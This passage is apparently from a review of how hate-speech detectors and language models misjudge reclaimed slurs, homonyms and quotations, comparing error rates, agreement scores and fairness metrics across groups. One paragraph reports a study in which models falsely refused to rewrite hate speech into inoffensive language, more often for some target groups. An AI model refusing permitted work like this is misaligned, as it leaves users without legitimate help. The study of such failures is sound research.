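Dorn and colleagues gave the sentences to Perspective, to a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and to three language models. They prompted the language models in three ways: with a definition of harm and the sentence alone, with an added statement that the author was or wasn't a member of the group, and with that statement plus four examples that explained the right answer. These are the F1 scores for finding harmful sentences:

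| Author and model | Sentence alone | Membership stated | Explained examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member: GPT-3.5 | 30 | 39 | 47 |
| Member: LLaMA 2 | 31 | 30 | 53 |
| Member: Mistral | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| Outsider: GPT-3.5 | 72 | 81 | 66 |
| Outsider: LLaMA 2 | 65 | 80 | 81 |
| Outsider: Mistral | 46 | 32 | 61 |

The scores for outsiders are higher mainly because more of their sentences count as harmful. A detector that flagged every sentence would score about 27 for members and 90 for outsiders. Given only the sentence, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful sentences by members, but only 18% of the members' sentences it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every sentence, that share would have been 15.5%.

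Telling the models that the author was a member of the targeted group helped only GPT-3.5. Adding examples with explanations helped both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 considerably, so the models could make some use of the author's identity when the prompt showed them how. A platform would rarely know the author's identity, and Chance and colleagues argue that guessing it would amount to surveillance.

Dorn and colleagues single out 464 sentences whose wording suggests that the author belongs to the targeted group, for example by saying "some of us". No detector's F1 score exceeded 24 on these, probably in part because few of the sentences were harmful. Every published recall for this set is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that there were only about 15 harmful sentences, and with so few, a handful of false positives lowers F1 sharply. Mistral reached 24 by flagging roughly 26 sentences,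 of which five were harmful. It missed ten harmful sentences but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5, when given the sentence alone, wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones.

The choice of slur also affected the language models far more than the annotators. When the prompt contained only the sentence, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. The models' share fell as the prompts included more context.

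Dorn and colleagues took their original tweets only from those that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, so their results probably overstate how often detectors flag reclaimed slurs in general. This selection biases the results most against Detoxify.

### Perspective's scores and its closure

Chance and colleagues compared Perspective with their own annotators on the 300 posts in their corpus, IYKYK. For each post, they took the share of annotators who wanted a moderation system to report it and subtracted Perspective's score for "identity attack", which runs from 0 to 1. This table gives the average size of the difference:

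| | If a member wrote it | If an outsider wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| f-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective received only the text, so it gave each post the same score regardless of the author. For the n-word, that score was much closer to the one annotators wanted when the author was an outsider. Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective in effect treated authors as outsiders and was likely to suppress Black users' speech.

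The high scores for the n-word support that conclusion, since no post containing it scored below 0.40, even when the author was paraphrasing a song by the rapper Noname. But the small 0.14 difference doesn't show that Perspective could pick out the harmful posts by outsiders. On average, 54% of annotators wanted such posts reported, and they disagreed about which ones. A service that gave every post a score near 0.54 might have come equally close.

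Perspective also misscored tweets containing the other words. Its score for the tweet about smoking 20 cigarettes was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported a member for it. It scored some insults too low, including one that called somebody a bitch who had never played sports.

These errors will soon matter less to moderators because Google is closing Perspective API. The service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers customers no direct help in moving to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about relying on one company's service as measurement infrastructure. After December, researchers will be unable to repeat the experiments described here that used Perspective. They already cannot run Hatebrain.

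### Eight possible replacements

Many platforms are turning to language models instead. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on the IYKYK posts, with Perspective for comparison. They expected general-purpose models to handle reclaimed slurs better than systems built for moderation, so they paired each moderation system with a related general model:

| General model | Moderation system | What the moderation system is built to return |
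|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Scores for hate, harassment and other harms |
| Llama 3 | LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm |
| Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma (Google) | The probability that a text breaks a written policy |
| WildChat | WildGuard (AllenAI) | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful |

The researchers asked the general models whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. They report that Omni-Moderation gave the same kind of written answer, but they also describe it as a service that returns scores and explain little about how it produced the text. For the other moderation systems, they counted a flag as "derogatory". They then compared all the answers with the annotators' majority view.

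They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two sets of labels would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators call 59 of 100 posts reclaimed, and a detector calls 50 of the 100 reclaimed. If the detector had chosen its 50 at random, it would match the annotators on about half the posts. If it matches them on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means the detector did worse than chance.

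Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 had a positive kappa (0.04). About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with a longer prompt.

The general models were not consistently better than the moderation systems. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Omni-Moderation, but ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, and Llama 3 and LlamaGuard 3 were almost level. Whether a system was built for moderation is therefore a poor guide to how it treats reclaimed slurs.

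WildGuard did worst. It flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and, judging by its accuracy of 37%, about 90% of the derogatory ones. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts. But its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, and the result is weak evidence of how well it does that.

LlamaGuard 3's mistakes are harder to justify because they contradict its written policy, which defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do that, but the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-slur at high rates, nearly always in the hate category.

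### How far to trust the agreement scores

The low scores for the n-word may reflect disagreement among annotators as much as failures by the detectors. When Chance and colleagues combined the two kinds of reclamation into one label, as the audit does, annotators' agreement was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-slur and −0.03 for the n-word, where 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling. If six people agree no more than they would at random, their majority view is close to arbitrary, and no detector could match it reliably. The detectors did best on "bitch", the word with the highest agreement.

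The audit's labels can also cause harmless uses to be counted as derogatory. Annotators could label a use as one of two kinds of reclamation or as neither, and Chance and Chang treated "neither" as derogatory, but many harmless uses aren't reclamation. If somebody reports that a stranger called them the f-slur, or uses its short form to mean a cigarette, annotators should choose "neither", and the audit would then count a system as correct for calling the post derogatory. IYKYK includes a separate question about whether each use is derogatory, which would have avoided this problem.

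The systems and the annotators also had slightly different tasks. Annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group. The audit's basic prompt included no information about the author, so a model could reasonably interpret the same words as more hostile.

The audit is good evidence that several widely used systems are unreliable on reclaimed slurs. However, its corpus has only 100 posts for each slur, which is too few to rank the systems precisely. The systems also date from about 2024, so the audit doesn't cover the best models of 2026.

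### What a longer prompt changed

Chance and Chang also tested whether better instructions would help. Their longer prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", described eight contexts in which people use slurs, and asked the model to assume that the author was a member of the group. They left LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard out of this test because the output format of those models doesn't change with the prompt.

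The longer prompt improved the labels of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Gemma 2 gained the most among the general models, but its F1 score for finding *reclaimed* uses rose only from 11 to 27. Most F1 scores for detectors measure how well they find abuse instead.

The researchers conclude that the task requires judgment that definitions alone can't provide. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the definitions, because the longer prompt also added the assumption about the author. Some of the improvement may have come from that assumption, which gave the models the same question the annotators had answered.

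Their analysis of the models' written reasons is more persuasive. The models repeated the longer prompt's wording whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling a use of the n-word derogatory. The models also stopped using some of the more specific terms they had produced unprompted, such as "affectionately" for "bitch".

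The models also had to name the context of each slur, such as a quotation or sarcasm. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but WildChat's fell from 28% to 5% because it nearly always gave one of the same three answers. Random guessing among the eight possible answers would score 12.5%.

The researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 45 to 64, the largest gain in the audit, but the change mostly made the model more lenient. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and some posts of both kinds dropped below 0.5, the researchers' threshold for counting a post as flagged.

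The larger fall for reclaimed posts might suggest that ShieldGemma had learned to distinguish them. The results for individual words suggest otherwise:

| | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| "bitch" | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |

Probabilities fell by similar amounts for both uses of the n-word, but for "bitch" they fell more in derogatory posts. The annotators judged the n-word to be reclaimed far more often than "bitch", so the mix of words could explain much of the overall difference.

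The score of 64 is also lower than the 74 that a system would have scored by never flagging anything, since most of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way. A platform that made the same change to its policy would remove fewer of these posts, but it would also miss more abuse.

### Newer models on HateCheck

Language models' results on HateCheck vary widely. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three models with several definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 71% of the reclaimed slurs, 26% of the harmless homonyms, 6% of the harmless profanity and 94% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

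Mistral flagged fewer than 24% of the reclaimed slurs but missed 39% of the hateful ones, while Llama 3 missed fewer than 6% of the hateful ones. Mistral was less likely to flag a slur of either kind, and neither model could both flag the hateful slurs and leave the reclaimed ones unflagged.

Current models do far better overall than Perspective did in 2020. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four models suited to labelling large amounts of text: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Perspective's results work out to 69%.

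Much of the improvement must come from harmless sentences, since Perspective got fewer than half of those right. The weakest of the four new models could have misjudged at most about 110 of the 1,165 harmless cases, while Perspective in 2020 misjudged 261 of the 314 counter-speech examples alone.

But these totals are a poor measure of how detectors treat reclaimed slurs, which make up only 81 of the harmless cases. A detector that flagged all 81 and got everything else right would have a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, almost exactly the best score Wang and Song report. They found that the models' false positives differed between target groups mainly because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. So in 2026, reclaimed slurs still caused false positives in models that got nearly everything else in the test right.

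## What do labels for the targeted group reveal about data and detectors?

An overall error rate can hide that a detector works well for one group and badly for another. To check for this, researchers need to know which group each post concerns. They can easily guess the group with a slur lexicon, because many of its entries are already labeled with the group they target.

### How a post inherits a label

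If a list gives "bimbo" the attribute gender, a program can assign that attribute to every post containing the word, without anyone reading the posts. Yin and Zubiaga did this for their three datasets, using the attributes of the Hatebase slurs and treating the words from No Swearing as general profanity. A post with both an ethnic slur and a gender slur counts under both attributes.

The simplest measure describes the data. For attribute *a* and class *c* (abuse, offensive or normal), it is:

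share(a, c) = posts in class c with a slur for a / all posts in class c

Two more measures describe a detector's mistakes:

false-positive rate(a) = harmless posts with a slur for a that the detector flags / all harmless posts with a slur for a

false-negative rate(a) = abusive posts with a slur for a that the detector misses / all abusive posts with a slur for a

The false-negative rate covers explicit abuse only. A post gets its target label from the slur it contains, so "I hate Muslims", which has no slur, would not count towards religion. The calculation would therefore exclude much of the abuse in AbuseEval and Founta.

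### Which slurs appear in which class

In AbuseEval and Founta, general profanity was much more common than any kind of slur. In Davidson, gender slurs were more common still. Yin and Zubiaga found these patterns across the classes:

| Attribute | Founta | Davidson | AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | About five times as common in abuse as in the other classes | Much more common in abuse than in offensive tweets, but also common in normal ones | Rare in every class |
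| Gender | Mostly in offensive tweets | Mostly in offensive tweets | Mostly in offensive tweets |
| Sexual orientation | Too rare to compare | Fairly common in abuse, very rare elsewhere | Too rare to compare |
| Nationality and class | Too rare to compare | Most common in normal tweets | Too rare to compare |

Ethnic slurs are five times as common in Founta's abuse class as in the other two, but that class has only 4,965 tweets, while the others have 95,031 between them. The abuse class therefore contains only about a fifth of the tweets with ethnic slurs (5 × 4,965 out of 5 × 4,965 + 95,031), so the fivefold difference doesn't mean that most tweets with such slurs are hateful.

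Nationality and class slurs were most common in Davidson's normal tweets, perhaps because some of the listed terms are also ordinary words. De Gibert and colleagues list "guinea" among Hatebase's nationality terms and "trash" among its class terms, so a tweet about taking out the trash could count as containing a class slur. Yin and Zubiaga don't report which words produced the matches, so this is only a likely explanation.

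### What people write and what annotators consider hateful

Ethnic slurs appear more in hate speech and gender slurs more in offensive language, for two plausible reasons. People may use the two kinds of slur differently, for example by calling a friend or a difficult exam a "bitch". Or annotators may judge sexism more leniently than racism. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their annotators tended to treat racism and homophobia as hate speech but sexism as merely offensive. Yin and Zubiaga add that European legal definitions of hate speech most often centre on race, followed by religion and sexual orientation.

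The share of tweets labelled as hate speech can't show whether one kind of hate speech is rarer or annotators miss it more often. Suppose annotators label 250 of 1,000 tweets with ethnic slurs as hate speech, but only 50 of 1,000 with gender slurs. These counts would result if the second group contained a fifth as much hate speech, but also if both groups contained 250 hateful tweets and the annotators recognised only a fifth of the sexist ones.

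The definition of abuse also affects how annotators label gender slurs. In Davidson and Founta, the abuse class contains only hate speech, so a careful annotator might decide that calling one woman a "bitch" insults her without attacking women as a group. But gender slurs were also more common in the offensive class in AbuseEval, which defines abuse more broadly and uses expert labels. Narrow definitions and lenient crowd workers therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, which suggests that some of it reflects how people use the words.

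These findings all describe the datasets. Yin and Zubiaga break down their classifiers' mistakes by class and by whether a tweet contains a keyword, but not by topic, so their paper doesn't establish whether the classifiers wrongly flag ethnic slurs more often than gender slurs.

### Comparing two error rates

An invented example shows how a researcher could check. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 60 of 200 harmless posts with ethnic slurs and 45 of 300 with gender slurs. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* based on *n* posts is:

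p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic slurs | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 36% |
| Gender slurs | 300 | 45 | 15% | 11% to 19% |

The difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval from 7.5 to 22.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the detector might still treat the two kinds of slur in exactly the same way. Here is one way the same totals could arise:

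| | Reclaimed uses flagged | Other harmless uses flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic slurs | 56 of 160 (35%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Gender slurs | 21 of 60 (35%) | 24 of 240 (10%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |

This detector tends to mistake reclaimed uses for hate speech, whichever attribute the slur targets. Its false-positive rate is higher for ethnic slurs only because more of the posts containing them are reclaimed uses.

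When Wang and Song tested current models on HateCheck, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only sentences that were identical except for the group's name, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

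*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, points out that comparisons like this also assume the labels are right. If annotators overlook sexist abuse, a detector that catches it will appear to have a high false-positive rate for gender slurs.

Rates are also less certain when a group has few posts. If the detector had flagged 6 of 20 posts with ethnic slurs, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 10% to 50%. For very small groups, the formula is unreliable. If the detector flagged none of five posts with religious slurs, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were certain. But a detector that wrongly flags 45% of such posts would still flag none of the five about one time in 20.

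### When the inherited label is wrong

Some slurs have several targets. "Bitch" can insult a woman for her gender or a gay man for his sexual orientation, and a researcher who counts it under only one attribute will change the results for both. Maronikolakis and colleagues had a similar difficulty with HATELEXICON and gave two labels to 45 of its 261 terms, including 24 of the 50 German terms.

The category a lexicon assigns to a word can also be debatable or irrelevant to the post. De Gibert and colleagues sorted the Hatebase words in hateful sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, by category. Ethnicity accounted for 42% and gender for 36%, a surprisingly large share on a forum devoted to race. The examples under gender include "bird", which may not have been an insult, and a slur for lesbians that could equally belong under sexual orientation.

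Many of the other matches may also have been ordinary words. Hatebase listed about 9.3% of the vocabulary in the hateful sentences, but also 6.6% of the vocabulary in the sentences without hate speech.

Religion accounted for 1.3% of the matches in the hateful sentences. The published percentages fit a total of 896 matches, which would make 12 for religion. Attacks on religion were not necessarily rare, because the count misses any that contain no slur. One of the paper's examples of hate speech, for instance, describes Islam as false and crude without using one.

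A post can also target more than one identity. A Black woman whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed for HateCheck described receiving abuse that was both "racialised and gendered". If such a post contains only a gender slur, the program will label it as gender alone. If it contains both kinds of slur, it will count once under each attribute, and neither total will show whether detectors have particular trouble with posts that target both. HateCheck doesn't cover combined identities either.

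A slur may insult a group that the person under attack does not belong to. For example, a schoolboy may call a straight classmate the f-slur. The label "sexual orientation" is reasonable because the word demeans gay people, but counting the classmate as a gay victim would be a mistake.

*Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) separated hate speech directed at a particular person or organisation from hate speech about a whole group. Directed hate speech was angrier and more informal, and often involved name-calling. Hate speech about groups was mostly about religion and used words such as "murder" and "exterminate", which don't belong on a slur list. Inherited labels therefore probably over-represent personal attacks and under-represent hostility towards religions.

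### An early count of targets

In *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016), Silva, Mondal and colleagues counted the targets of online hate by searching a year of English posts for a sentence pattern. The posts included 512 million from Twitter and 27.55 million from Whisper, an anonymous messaging app. The pattern was "I", an optional intensifier such as "really", a verb such as "hate", and a target. The target could be any word followed by "people", or one of the 116 Hatebase words with an offensiveness score above 50 out of 100.

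They found 20,305 matching tweets and 7,604 matching posts on Whisper. They then sorted the most common targets into categories by hand:

| Category | Example | Twitter | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | "black people" | 48.7% | 19.3% |
| Behaviour | "insecure people" | 37.1% | 35.8% |
| Physical | "obese people" | 3.4% | 14.1% |
| Sexual orientation | "gay people" | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| Class | "rich people" | 1.1% | 3.6% |
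| Ethnicity | "chinese people" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Gender | "pregnant people" | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Disability | "bipolar people" | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Religion | "jewish people" | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Other | "drunk people" | 6.5% | 12.8% |

The "-a" spelling of the n-word accounted for 31% of all matching tweets. Without it, the race category would fall to 26% of the remaining matches and behaviour would rise to 54%. "White people" was also about twice as common a target as "black people" on Twitter, so the race category doesn't measure hatred towards Black people.

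The sentence pattern also affected the results. It would miss "I hate Muslims" and "I hate women" because neither contains a slur or the word "people". That probably helps explain why religion accounted for only about 14 tweets.

Silva and colleagues checked 100 sampled matches and judged that all of them expressed hatred of somebody. But their definition included sentences like "I hate rude people", which most definitions of hate speech would exclude. The table is therefore better evidence of which groups people name in such sentences than of which groups face the most hate speech.

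### Writing the group into the test

HateCheck avoids inherited labels by inserting the group's name into a prepared sentence. "I hate [group]" becomes seven test cases, one for each group, and the researchers know the target of each because they chose it. Röttger and colleagues made 421 such cases for every group:

| Accuracy | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
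| Women | 35% | 52% | 81% | 23% |
| Trans people | 69% | 69% | 81% | 26% |
| Gay people | 74% | 74% | 81% | 26% |
| Black people | 70% | 72% | 81% | 27% |
| Disabled people | 71% | 37% | 80% | 23% |
| Muslims | 72% | 74% | 80% | 28% |
| Immigrants | 71% | 59% | 81% | 26% |

The classifier trained on Davidson was wrong more than twice as often for women as for any other group. The one trained on Founta did worst for disabled people. Both use the same kind of model, so the difference most likely comes from their training data.

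Davidson's labels may be too lenient on gender slurs. Most of the dataset's gender slurs are in tweets labeled offensive, which the classifier learned to treat as not hateful. But it would have learned this whether the labels were lenient or the tweets really weren't hateful, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either.

Perspective and SiftNinja treated the groups almost equally, but neither was much more accurate than a rule that ignores the text. Of each group's 421 sentences, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Flagging every sentence would be 77% accurate, only slightly below Perspective, and flagging none would be 23% accurate, about the same as SiftNinja.

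The group that a classifier handles worst also depends on the language. In Multilingual HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues tested one classifier in French, Italian and Mandarin with the same seven groups. It scored lowest for gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and Black people in Mandarin. Women and immigrants had the two highest scores in all three languages. The classifier's Spanish training data came from a contest on hate speech against those two groups, which may well explain their high scores.

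### Labels on real posts

Test sentences are tidier than real posts, so other researchers have asked people to label the groups involved in real posts. In *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of short posts, annotators marked which communities each post targeted. They could name Muslims as the target of a post that contained no slur, but a program relying on a slur lexicon could not.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released a collection of nearly two million comments, 450,000 of them labelled for the identities they mention. An abusive comment can mention a group without attacking it. For example, "My gay brother got married, and you're an idiot for asking" mentions a gay man but insults the person being addressed.

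With labels like these, researchers can compare groups in several ways. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, Dixon and colleagues introduced three measures in 2018. The *false positive equality difference* adds up how far each group's false-positive rate is from the overall rate:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(g)|

In the invented example, the detector wrongly flags 105 of 500 posts overall, or 21%. The rate is 9 points higher than that for ethnic slurs and 6 points lower for gender slurs, so the total is 15 points. A detector with equal rates would score 0. The *false negative equality difference* is the same sum for missed abuse. Both sums tend to grow as researchers add groups, so they are hard to compare between studies.

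These two measures also depend on the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a post. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Dixon's third measure, *pinned AUC*, is the AUC of a sample in which half the posts concern one group and half come from the dataset as a whole. Dixon and others later found that it could mislead when groups had different proportions of abusive posts. A single number can also conceal biases that offset each other. Borkan and colleagues replaced it with three separate measures:

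| Measure | Harmless posts | Abusive posts | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The detector confuses harmless and abusive posts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Mention the group | Do not mention it | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Do not mention it | Mention the group | Missed abuse for the group |

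Suppose a detector gives these scores to eight posts:

| | Harmless | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Other posts | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 |

The subgroup AUC is a perfect 1, because both abusive posts about gay people score higher than both harmless ones. But a threshold of 0.5 would flag all four. Raising it to 0.8 would leave the harmless ones unflagged but miss all the abusive posts about something else. The BPSN AUC reflects this problem by comparing harmless posts about gay people with abusive posts about something else. The abusive post scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.70 against 0.65), so the value is 0.25.

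A small bias can leave all three AUCs at 1 if every abusive post still scores above every harmless one. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the *average equality gap*, which compares posts of the same class:

gap = ½ − P(an abusive post about something else scores higher than an abusive post about the group)

A gap of 0 means that neither set of posts tends to score higher, and a gap of −0.5 or 0.5 means that one set always does. The gap has a matching version for harmless posts.

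*HateXplain* combines each of the three AUCs across its groups with a power mean:

M = ((1/N) Σ mᵖ)^(1/p)

Here, *m* is a group's AUC and *N* is the number of groups. A negative *p* gives more weight to low scores. With *p* = −5, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 average about 0.67 instead of 0.75, so a high score on one group does less to offset a low score on another.

### Errors by target in recent detectors

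Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC to compare five commercial services on posts about eight groups. They included equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts for each group, which reduces the measure's main weakness. Overall, the services were most accurate on posts about women and noticeably less accurate on posts about disabled, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people.

In one set of 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's text moderation service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

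But the ranking of the groups changed between datasets. On Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments, OpenAI's service scored lowest for LGBTQIA+ people (72%), while on HateXplain it scored highest for them (95%). A result from a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a service is worse for a particular group.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found nearly the opposite pattern. Average AUC was highest for LGBTQ+ targets (0.69) and lowest for women (0.57), and it was only slightly higher for Black (0.58), Muslim (0.59) and white (0.59) targets than for women. Different models and posts could explain the reversal. The models had trouble with every group, since even 0.69 is a poor AUC.

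*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by language models, and harmless remarks about gay people caused many of the detectors' errors. Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome".

Whether a language model refuses a task can also depend on which group the text targets. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. The models were especially likely to refuse if the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology.

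Wang and Song's test provides the clearest evidence of unequal treatment because the sentences differ only in the group. For each sentence, they compared a model's error for one group with its average error for the other six:

excess error(g) = average over sentences of (error for g − mean error for the other six groups)

The models' high overall accuracy did not show that some of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than those about other groups. Hy4 Preview's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women.

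The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4's explanation described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song examined 30 sentences about women for Hy4. In 22 of them, its explanations denied that the attack was on a group or treated it as personal, but identified an attack on a protected group when the sentence named another one. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but the contrast resembles how Davidson's annotators tended to treat sexism as offensive rather than hateful.

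Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't clearly reduce the excess for women. It fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In its explanations for the additional misses, Hy4 wrote that immigrants weren't on the list.

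## What reduces mistakes on non-abusive uses?

Better sampling, clearer annotator instructions and definitions in moderation prompts can each prevent some mistakes. Researchers have also tried giving detectors information that a word list leaves out, such as a word's possible meanings, the community where a post appeared, or a description of its author. These additions usually helped less than one might expect.

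### Choosing the right meaning

Homonyms should be the easiest harmless uses to recognise, because dictionaries already list their different meanings. HateWiC ("Hateful Word in Context"; Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alacam, 2024) tests whether software can tell hateful meanings from harmless ones. It contains about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary. Three people judged whether a particular term in each sentence had a hateful meaning there, and the software has to predict the majority's answer.

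Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, tested two versions of the language model Llama 3 and compared them with the earlier results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not hateful" | 53% |
| Llama 2, prompt only | 68% |
| Llama 3, tuned to human preferences | 68% |
| The same model, trained further on HateWiC | 71% |
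| Llama 3, without preference tuning | 76% |
| The same model, trained further on HateWiC | 76% |
| Best method based on BERT | 78% |

BERT, a much older model, did slightly better than either version of Llama 3. Hoeken and colleagues found that adding a definition of the word, or information about the annotator, could improve the BERT-based methods.

An accuracy of 78% is better than it sounds, because the annotators disagreed about 42% of the sentences. A single annotator matched the majority about 86% of the time, even with their own vote counted in the majority, so software can't be expected to do much better than 86%.

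The preference-tuned Llama 3 lost accuracy mainly because it missed hateful meanings. Loftus and colleagues suggest that this kind of tuning makes a model less likely to label anything hateful. A platform using such a model might receive fewer complaints about false positives, but only because the model flagged less.

The models also predicted how many annotators would find a meaning hateful. The best accuracy was 39%, compared with 33% for always answering "none", so these models would be little help in finding posts that people are likely to disagree about.

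Dictionary examples are chosen to illustrate a meaning, so they are probably clearer than most social media posts. Knowing the meaning also helps less with reclaimed uses and with quotations, in which a slur keeps its usual insulting meaning.

### Combining a list with a language model

Liartis and colleagues used a word list to supply these meanings to a language model. They built vocabularies from Wiktionary for English, French (1,644 entries) and Greek (288 entries). People filtered the Greek terms, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 filtered the English and French ones and wrote the descriptions in all three languages. Two legal experts checked every Greek entry and a tenth of the others, and found Claude's work satisfactory in over 90% of cases.

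The system checks each post in two ways:

1. A program reduces the words to their dictionary forms and looks for listed terms. If several entries match, it keeps the longest.
2. For each match, the language model reads the post and the term's description, and decides which meaning fits. If it can't tell, the prompt tells it to favour a harmless one.
3. The model decides whether the use is hateful and explains why. The prompt asks it to allow for quotations, reclaimed uses and people describing themselves.
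4. Separately, the model reads the post without the vocabulary and looks for attacks on people because of their identity. This check can catch "he's a Muslim, so he's a terrorist", which contains no slur.
5. The system flags the post if either check finds hate speech. If both do, the model combines their explanations.

Asking the model to identify a term's meaning before judging its use seems to have helped. With an earlier prompt, the model tended to flag every listed term, whatever it meant in the post. The model also flagged quotations, especially in news headlines, until the researchers told it not to. They noticed these improvements in small samples and didn't measure them separately.

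For the main test, 18 people from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights labelled 1,600 tweets, with three people judging each one. The researchers compared the combined system with the language model working without the vocabulary. They tried both Claude and smaller models based on Llama:

| | Precision: model alone | Precision: with vocabulary | Recall: model alone | Recall: with vocabulary |
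|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 93% | 92% | 76% | 89% |
| English, Llama-based | 87% | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| French, Claude | 96% | 96% | 86% | 91% |
| French, Llama-based | 93% | 92% | 53% | 73% |
| Greek, Claude | 76% | 75% | 87% | 92% |
| Greek, Llama-based | 85% | 82% | 75% | 86% |

The vocabulary raised recall every time but never raised precision. Because the system flags a post if either the model or the vocabulary check does, adding the vocabulary can catch abuse the model missed but can't remove the model's flags on harmless posts.

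Requiring both checks to agree would remove some false positives but make the system miss most hate speech, because the vocabulary check alone found only about 30% of it in each language with Claude.

The comparison also slightly favours the vocabulary, because the prompt for the model alone included an instruction to ignore slurs that weren't aimed at anyone. When the researchers asked the model to look for derogatory terms too, its results improved a little but stayed below the combined system's.

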